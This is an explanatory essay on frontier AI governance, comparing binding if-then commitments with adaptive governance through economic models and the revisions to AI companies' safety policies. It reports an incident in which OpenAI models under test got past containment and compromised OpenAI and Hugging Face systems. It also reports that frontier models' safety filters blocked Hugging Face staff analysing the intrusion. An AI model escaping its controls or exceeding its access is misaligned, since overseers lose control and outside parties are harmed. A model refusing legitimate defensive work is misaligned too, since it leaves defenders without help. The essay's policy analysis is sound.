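# Binding Rules or the Capacity to Adapt: The Debate over How to Govern Frontier AI

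## What are the two approaches, and who favours which?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies, legislatures and public agencies all try to keep these systems from causing serious harm, and much of the disagreement about how to do it is over when to decide on a response. Suppose a company tests its newest model before release and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks. The company or its government may have written a rule for this years ago, such as one that stops work until certain safeguards are in place. Otherwise, executives and officials decide that week, with whatever staff, information and legal powers they have.

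In an early survey of 51 experts reported in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% thought that AI labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This leaves open what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous, and whether that is decided before or after testing.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem in July 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had a written policy, but people still had to work out under pressure whether it applied. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside safety experts believed the incident may have crossed the policy's "critical" threshold,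 at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote, but it later paused some training while it hardened its systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had seen early signs of trouble in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant.

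### When to decide, and what to act on

A precommitment rule is a decision that a company or government fixes in advance to limit what it may do later. Many such rules, called if-then commitments, have a trigger (if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place or work stops). Under adaptive governance, policymakers instead leave the substantive rules open and revise them as evidence arrives.

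Two other terms come up often. Resilience is society's ability to avoid, withstand and recover from harm, given the AI capabilities that exist. Institutional capacity is the staff, information, legal powers and procedures that let a government act competently when it chooses to. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds the ability to build political support to this list.

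People often argue as if restrictive rules and early decisions were the same thing, and as if resilience and waiting were the same thing. They are separate matters. One question is when the decision gets made. Another is whether it acts on the AI or on the society around it. All four combinations occur:

| | Acts on the AI | Acts on society |
|---|---|---|
| **Decided now** | Company safety policies | A fixed deadline for hospitals to repair known software flaws |
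| **Decided later** | The US suspension of two Anthropic models | Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion |

A company safety policy sets out how a developer will test its models for severe risks and which protections it will then apply. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later counted twelve that had done so. The hospital deadline is an invented example, but building codes have long worked the same way, since they require builders to meet an earthquake standard before anyone knows when an earthquake will come.

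The suspension was much more improvised, although the government already had the power to act. In mid-2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan describes the government as restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency.

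Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the team tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The team switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A restriction that a company had placed on its AI beforehand thus hindered the people trying to limit the damage.

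One combination can also turn into another over time. OpenAI improvised its response to the incident, then wrote a new rule as a precommitment for future cases. For its most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A precommitment can also be permissive. A legislature can bind itself, or the legislatures below it, *not* to regulate, as the moratorium on state AI laws sought by some members of the US Congress would do. Someone who dislikes rigid rules because nobody can foresee the future has the same reason to be wary of this moratorium.

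### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Whichever approach a government takes, it has to cope with the fact that law changes more slowly than technology. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". (Confusingly, "pacing" on its own has come to mean something else in the AI debate: deliberately slowing the rate at which capabilities advance.)

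The policy analyst Adam Thierer, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), attributed the gap partly to the technology, since inventions build on one another, and partly to the public, which takes up new tools quickly and then expects better ones. He also blamed governments, which he thought had become worse at adapting. AI has widened the gap. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, pointed out that within four years, the length of one US presidential term, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

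The two basic ways to close such a gap are to slow the technology and to speed up the law. The pacing problem doesn't show which is better. If legislatures are slow, a decision they put off until the danger is obvious may come too late, which favours writing rules early. But the same slowness also means an early rule will stay on the books long after the technology has moved past it.

The Collingridge dilemma is a further problem. In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) observed that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. For example, countries began to clean up cars only after millions of polluting ones were on the road.

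Many writers take the dilemma as a reason to regulate early, while the technology is still easy to change. Thierer objects that this brings in the precautionary principle, the idea that developers should have to prove an innovation harmless before they may use it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, explains that Collingridge himself wanted societies to make decisions they could correct later, rather than rely on better forecasting. That meant keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error and preventing any single technology from becoming too entrenched. On this reading, his advice only partly supports each side, because he would have objected to leaving a technology alone until it was everywhere and, for the same reason, to a law that nobody could undo.

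*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes AI policy's version of this worry, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench a weak or badly aimed measure, and one that waits for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The paper proposes a form of adaptive governance that would treat different classes of risk differently, change how public bodies work internally, and prefer policies that hold up under several possible futures for AI.

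*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real in practice but far from crippling. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm in familiar ways, as with pollutants from combustion, and where a small number of competent operators could build precautions into their equipment and routines, as in aviation and nuclear power. They struggled with capabilities that were diffuse and hard to define. Frontier AI to some degree resembles both the successes and the cases where regulators struggled. Only a handful of companies build it, which should help, but "general-purpose" is a very loosely defined capability.

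According to the article, letting regulation lag and then catch up counts as a success only if the thing being harmed will not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage. Much of the debate over frontier AI is about whether that condition holds.

### Accelerationists, resilience advocates and the safety-focused

Accelerationists want AI to advance quickly and object, for different reasons, to restricting it before harm has appeared. Thierer argues that advocates of early control seldom say what their rules would contain, and that societies have always adapted to new technology by what he calls muddling through. History supports him, but the earlier technologies gave people time to adapt. The writer Larry Downes, whose 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption* contains one of the best-known statements of the pacing problem, went further than Thierer and mostly welcomed the gap between technology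 and law. President Trump's reason is strategic. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports his view that slowing down would let China catch up.

Resilience advocates focus more on protecting society than on controlling the model. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever the leading companies do, so they want to make hospitals, software maintainers and ordinary users harder to hurt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for this over restricting who may hold powerful models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew a similar lesson from the attack on his company. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". He has an interest in that conclusion because his business depends on open models, but his team's trouble with the safety filters lends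 it some support.

The safety-focused camp worries most about losing control of AI systems, which might be irreversible. Its members therefore tend to want limits on the AI itself, set before the danger arrives. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand control to AI systems that build their own successors unless those systems were clearly aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what their developers intend. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that security measures would be futile once such recursive self-improvement was well under way. Others are less categorical. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that until the Hugging Face incident he would have called a forced slowdown premature. He wanted more transparency, more state capacity and a requirement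 that any lab unable to pass safety tests pause its frontier work.

That list could appear in a paper on adaptive governance, and the camps overlap in other ways too. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) favours "soft law", meaning informal and experimental arrangements that the parties revise as they go. Advocates of adaptive governance want much the same flexibility, but many of them want stronger state backing for it.

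The overlap was clearest in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies that appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one estimate that Mowshowitz reproduces, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed.

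The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They wanted to start building the institutional capacity to pace research at once and decide later whether to slow down, which is close to what some writers call radical optionality. They turned to government because of competition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single lab could risk slowing down alone.

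This kind of request could attract people who agreed on little else. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, signed it. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser now at OpenAI, also signed. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Vie McCoy, another signer from OpenAI, promised her accelerationist followers that she would fight any permanent pause. Soares thought the letter understated the danger.

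By September some of the same people were asking for more than an option. On 3 September the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026) that the heads of two rival companies had publicly agreed with Amodei. Trump rejected the idea and blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. The Chinese government, whose cooperation Amodei's plan would eventually need, dismissed the calls as fearmongering.

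## When is it better to commit now, and when to wait?

Economists and legal scholars studied the choice between committing and waiting long before anyone applied it to AI, mostly in work on inflation, savings and dams.

### The case for committing

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes the best-known argument for binding a government. Suppose a government doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for dams or levees there. Builders don't believe it, because they know that once people live on the plain, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build, and army engineers later put up the levees. The government did what was best at every step and still got an outcome it didn't want. A law against building there would have prevented this.

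Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best today will look worth breaking later. It can arise even when officials are competent and honest. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households, because people act today on what they expect the government to do later. Patents are another example. Once someone has invented a drug, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone copy it, but if the government made a habit of this, people would soon invent less.

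AI companies could end up in the same position as the builders. Suppose a government says it will shut down any AI system that fails a safety test. If a company expects officials to relent once millions of people depend on the system, it has less reason to make sure the system passes.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggested, for example, that new tax and monetary rules take effect only two years after Congress passes them. Two years is a very long time for frontier AI. Kydland and Prescott also allowed an exception for emergencies, which in AI policy would bring back discretion in the cases people worry about most.

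Commitment can also protect people from their own future wishes. The philosopher Jon Elster's standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about everyday versions, such as putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. In the flood plain example, by contrast, the government's goal stays the same and only its circumstances change. A company that promises to pause could face both problems, and Anthropic's changes to its own safety policy may be an example. A company that can rewrite its own policy also lacks the equivalent of a crew who would ignore Ulysses' orders.

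### The case for waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much preserving it will be worth. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't get the valley back, but if it waits a year, it can still either build or preserve. When people expect to learn more, keeping the choice open has a benefit, called option value, that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out. This benefit exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

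Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument, because it favours delaying whichever act can't be undone, which may be building the technology or passing the law. This is the evidence dilemma again. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for transformative AI, likewise warns against acting too early or too late.

Much depends on which mistake is harder to reverse. Nobody can recall a model once copies of it are all over the internet, and a loss of control over AI might be permanent. Legislatures can repeal laws, even if they often don't. For the most extreme harms, the value of keeping options open mostly supports holding back the technology. For ordinary harms, it can instead support waiting to legislate. A company can fix a chatbot that gives poor tax advice within days, while a clumsy statute about chatbots may last for decades.

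Waiting is also useful only if people learn something from it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, where understanding improves as time passes, from learning by doing, where people find out what a technology does by developing it or using it at a larger scale. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a case where society learns about the risks over time. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. They also find that if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

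If people learn about a technology mainly by using it, a delay teaches them much less, so it may be better to let the technology go ahead and deal with harms as they appear. The economist Joshua Gans finds that tools applied after harm occurs, especially legal liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. This makes sense for harms that a company can pay for, but is less reassuring for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no working courts.

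### How much freedom to leave

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) put the two arguments into one model in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. A woman wants to save for old age but knows she will be tempted to spend. She also knows that an unforeseen event, such as an illness, may give her a good reason to spend. If she locks all her savings away, she can't respond to the illness, but she will spend too much if she locks none of them away.

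Her best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. If the distribution of her possible needs meets a certain condition, this minimum is the only restriction she needs. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be.

A simple version has two possible levels of need, low (L) and high (H). Let β be the weight she will give the future when tempted, as a fraction of the weight she thinks it deserves. If β is close enough to 1, she can leave both options open and lose nothing. If β is below L/H, she does best to remove the choice entirely. For example, if an emergency doubles the value of having money now, L/H is one half, and some freedom is worth keeping only if she will give the future at least half the weight she thinks it deserves. The right amount of freedom therefore depends on how biased the later decision will be compared with how much circumstances vary.

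The same mathematics applies to governments that like spending money more than their citizens do, and the result is a spending cap. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards that companies could exceed.

The trade-off exists only because nobody else can check whether the woman needs the money. If an outsider could verify the illness, she could sign a contract that released her savings only if she fell ill. An if-then commitment is this kind of contract. So the better outside evaluators become at verifying what a model can do, the less flexibility a company gives up by committing in advance.

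Ambrus and Egorov (2013) later corrected two of the model's results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that the best plan may let people break the limit if they accept a penalty that only wastes resources. An AI rule could work like this if it had an escape clause that was painful to use.

Lawyers have a similar debate about rules and standards. A rule tells people what to do before they act ("don't drive faster than 55 miles an hour"), while a standard leaves a court to fill in the details afterwards ("don't drive dangerously fast"). In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared what they cost. Rules cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, but standards cost more each time someone applies them. Rules therefore make most sense when the same situation keeps coming up, as it does with speeding.

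Frontier AI involves few developers and many new situations, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours standards over rules. Courts usually apply a standard only after the harm has happened. But a standard is still law, so a government can enforce a duty to take reasonable care even if it hasn't yet decided what reasonable care means for a particular model. A legislature can therefore commit to acting now and leave the details until later.

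### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a technology has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. It yields 100 if it is safe and loses 500 if it is dangerous. A government can go ahead now, or wait one period and find out for certain whether the technology is dangerous. Waiting cuts the benefit from 100 to 85.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 |
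| Wait, then always heed a warning | 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 |
| Wait, then ignore a warning with probability *q* | 76.5 − 50*q* |
| Follow a fixed rule that wrongly stops the safe technology with probability *m* | 76.5 × (1 − *m*) |

Waiting gives up 13.5 in expected benefits but avoids an expected loss of 50, so a government that heeds warnings should wait. Waiting is worth less if whoever decides later might ignore a warning because of lobbying, elections or a rival's progress. The fixed rule always stops the dangerous technology. Its weakness is misspecification, meaning that the measurable proxy it relies on may not track the risk. This can happen when a law uses computing power to decide which models are dangerous.

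The rule does better than waiting when *m*, the chance that it wrongly stops the safe technology, is below about 0.65*q*, where *q* is the chance that officials would ignore a warning. If they would ignore one warning in five, for example, the rule is better if it wrongly stops the safe technology less than 13% of the time. If they would ignore more than about 73% of warnings, waiting is worse than going ahead at once, because the government bears the losses from delay and then mostly disregards what it has learned.

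If better defences halve the loss from 500 to 250, the rule beats waiting only when *m* is below about 0.33*q*, so it has to be twice as accurate as before. If they cut the loss to less than 135, going ahead immediately beats both the rule and waiting. This supports the case for resilience, but only if the defences work against the danger in question.

The probability of danger matters at least as much. If it is 0.01 instead of 0.1, going ahead now has an expected value of 94, and waiting has one of only about 84. If it is 0.2, going ahead now has an expected value of −20, and the rule beats waiting whenever *m* is below about 1.5*q*. Accelerationists and safety-focused writers could therefore agree on this reasoning and still recommend opposite policies. Much of the apparent disagreement about rules may be about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be.

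The example leaves out partial warnings. Real safety tests often give ambiguous results, and even well-meaning officials can misread them. This ambiguity doesn't clearly favour discretion, because a rule that depends on the same tests will also sometimes let a dangerous model through.

The arithmetic also depends on the loss having a limit. If the loss is large enough, any chance that a warning will be ignored makes the rule better than waiting, even if the rule stops almost every safe technology. Someone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility can get this result from almost any numbers, so the arithmetic is no longer much help.

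The example's most important omission is rivals. Its government gets a smaller benefit by waiting, but a company that waits may lose everything to a competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe does little to restrain a race between rivals, because a catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike. Neither side makes itself safer by letting the other go first, so both race as if the risk were not there.

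*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Commitment devices can help in some of the settings the model covers.

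Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) when two firms would slow down without government intervention. In their analysis, evenly matched firms both pause when their AI models are only slightly ahead of what is safe, but race once they are far ahead. Racing at full speed also remains an equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) even if safety progresses almost as fast as AI can. Rivalry strengthens the case for a commitment that binds all competitors, but weakens the case for a company to bind only itself.

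### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

The worked example assumes that a government knows what its rule will achieve. For AI, nobody knows how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a regulator might commit anyway.

The model follows one AI lab from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top human experts in virtually every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, and the lab starts with half of it in research that makes models more capable, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its risk at any moment is:

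risk per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the models' capability, *h* is the monthly danger of having a model that capable in use, and *k* is the danger of each further step up in capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the risk from then on. Slower progress therefore gives safety research more time, but it also means more months spent with each dangerous model.

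The regulator can reallocate computing power as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The best plan that takes computing power only from customers puts more than a third of all computing power into safety research at the start and lowers that share to 5% by the midpoint. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the plan cuts it to 51%, and if it is 25%, to 14%. Capability research doesn't slow down. Customers give up less when safety work is done early, because models are weaker and computing power is scarcer, and early work protects against everything that comes later. With the same limit on customer losses, a constant safety share would cut the 75% only to about 58%.

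These figures are assumptions, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the beginning would cut the 75% to 40%, and so assumed from the outset that safety research works quite well.

These calculations also assume that the regulator knows how safety research works. To remove that assumption, Gan had the regulator commit to constant shares of computing power before learning which of 13 possible versions of safety research was the true one. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, committing early raised the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with the best constant shares for that version. Not knowing the true version adds little risk here because it doesn't change which plans are feasible, and roughly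 the same plan is best in each case.

When safety work also advances capabilities, the worst-case loss rises to about 5 to 8 points. The extra safety work delays progress less and costs customers less, so an informed regulator would have chosen more of it. This matters in practice because research meant to make models more reliable often makes them more useful too.

Committing to a rule loses little in the model, which supports adopting rules early, but only to a limited extent. The model assumes that the regulator can see exactly how the lab uses its computing power, always enforces the rule and faces no rival that reacts. It therefore leaves out the time inconsistency that makes commitment attractive and much of the misspecification that makes it dangerous. A rule can also be close to the best available and still barely reduce the risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive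 as assumed, full-speed development leads to catastrophe 98% of the time, and the chosen rule lowers this only to about 97%.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) compares fixed shares of computing power with a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. A regulator that fixes the shares knows when each capability will arrive but not how dangerous the process will be, while one that sets a ceiling limits the danger but doesn't know how long the lab will have to wait. The ceiling delays the lab by as much as 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

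A regulator that can't rule out the half-productivity case can't promise both to respect the ceiling and to keep the delay under 12 months, whatever rule it uses. This is a problem if a rival is about a year behind. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows the lab by reserving most of its computing power for customers and safety raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Gan's two papers are consistent with each other, because a regulator may be able to choose a reasonable rule without knowing how well safety research works, even though it can't promise a safe result.

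A regulator could also try to avoid the choice between commitment and flexibility. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what a company has privately learned about its technology, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. The regulator caps how much the company can scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives, but the company can still go slower. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that policies without this kind of guarantee can do extremely badly when the company learns in an unfavourable way.

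Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later, so it needs no prior commitment. This is probably the best theoretical argument for adaptive governance. But it requires a regulator that can enforce a hard cap from the first day and wants the same thing in every period. If political pressure or a foreign rival can change what the regulator wants, the regulator may raise the cap when it should lower it, and something outside the regulator would then have to bind it.

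## Have AI companies' if-then commitments held?

AI companies' if-then commitments have only partly held. Companies have mostly kept promises that called for a specific safeguard and weren't too burdensome, but they have loosened or rewritten promises to stop work if safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, mainly because its leaders judged that they should, not because a written rule required it.

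### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His main example is an AI model that could stand in for a human expert and advise people on building chemical or biological weapons. A commitment about such a model has four parts:

1. The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the point where the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.
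2. The test shows whether a model is near that point. Ideally, researchers would ask talented amateurs to build a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can safely run that experiment. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology.
3. The required safeguard has two halves. Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to get hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
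4. The consequence applies if the developer can't provide the safeguard. It may not release the model or even store it, and will probably have to pause development as the threshold gets close.

Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about the risk could still agree to an if-then commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year will expect the safeguards to be needed then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. Neither has to persuade the other first, as long as both would recognise the threshold when a model reached it.

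Easier tests make it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that fails a biology exam probably can't guide someone through building a biological weapon, so the developer has little reason to worry. The developer learns much less from a pass, because the exam leaves out laboratory work. Karnofsky suggested that developers act while a model still seems some way short of the threshold, to leave a margin for error.

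### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable, and to pause if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained that promise.

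The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was largely meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

Anthropic began loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy well before 2026. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in October 2024 the company reduced one threshold to a checkpoint, stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance, and lengthened the maximum gap between full evaluations from three months to six.

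In May 2025 Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that about a week earlier the company had weakened the level's security requirements, which no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic considered this a minor change.

Until version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's central promise was to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now keeps two lists: what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It won't commit to following the second, more demanding list if other developers don't. It also stopped listing controls for future safety levels, because it had found such lists too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is under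 control.

Two kinds of document replaced the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. The company publicly grades its own progress but describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what protections are in place and why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

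Under version 3.0, outsiders must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this definition, and its own officers and oversight bodies decide whether the redactions are significant.

Anthropic (2026) explained the changes when it released the new version, saying the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are also available.

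The company had also hoped that governments would step in as models crossed the thresholds, but governments had moved slowly. It also thought that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for future models. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

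### Was this a broken promise or a repair?

Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, treats the new version as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list of complaints about the company, including that it abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. The timing supports him. Anthropic kept its promise while the safeguards were manageable, then changed it before reaching the levels where they might not be, as one would expect from time inconsistency.

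Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting state AI laws when they were unpopular and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is closer to his side, arguing that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

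Anthropic's defenders have other good points. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It could also have kept the old structure and quietly defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but it said openly that it had considered and rejected this option.

Still, the reasons Anthropic gave don't all support the same change. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write better tests, not to drop the promise to stop. The difficulty of building a safeguard isn't a reason to drop it either, because Anthropic had promised to stop if it couldn't build one.

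Only the argument about rivals justifies dropping the promise. Anthropic thinks that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. This could well be true, but it was almost as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company acknowledged in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The main change was that Anthropic had less hope that governments would act. In the new version, it therefore seems to have fixed the tests but retreated from the promised consequence.

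Another criticism is that AI has already passed thresholds that people once thought alarming, without the response they had promised. The clearest case involves autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In 2023 Anthropic said it would automatically apply stricter safeguards to a model with this ability. In October 2024 it changed the threshold to a checkpoint, so that such a model would only prompt further evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic replies that it chose the original threshold as a placeholder while it learned more, and that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for ASL-3 after all.

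Something similar may be happening with AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for this capability, only six months after version 3.0. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

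A company that says a threshold was badly chosen may be right each time. People who wrote rules in 2023 were guessing about models that didn't exist, so some of their guesses were bound to be wrong. But the company that has to act on a threshold also decides whether it was a mistake. Changes would be more convincing if Anthropic made them well before a model came close to the threshold, if an outsider agreed with them, and if they sometimes made the policy stricter. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0, so it has many chances to adjust a threshold as a model approaches it.

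### What happens if a rival moves first?

All three of the leading US developers have given themselves some room to change their safeguards because of what competitors do.

| Company and version | When it may do less | What it still promises in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has no clear lead, and some close rivals lack strong safety measures | To keep its current protections and publish its view of the risk |
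| OpenAI, April 2025 | It confirms that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | To announce the change, check that it doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | No specific conditions |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the tightest of these clauses, because it applies only if a rival acts first and OpenAI admits that it is lowering its standards. Google DeepMind warned only that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, was also looser than the other two. Karnofsky noted that it didn't tie particular safeguards to particular thresholds, and the company allowed itself to add further protocols instead of pausing.

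Anthropic's version instead lists two situations in which the company *will* delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches those measures.

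This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That case appears to be the most dangerous in models of racing firms, and many people in the industry see the present in roughly those terms.

### Did a written rule cause OpenAI's pauses?

Under its framework, OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the recommendation.

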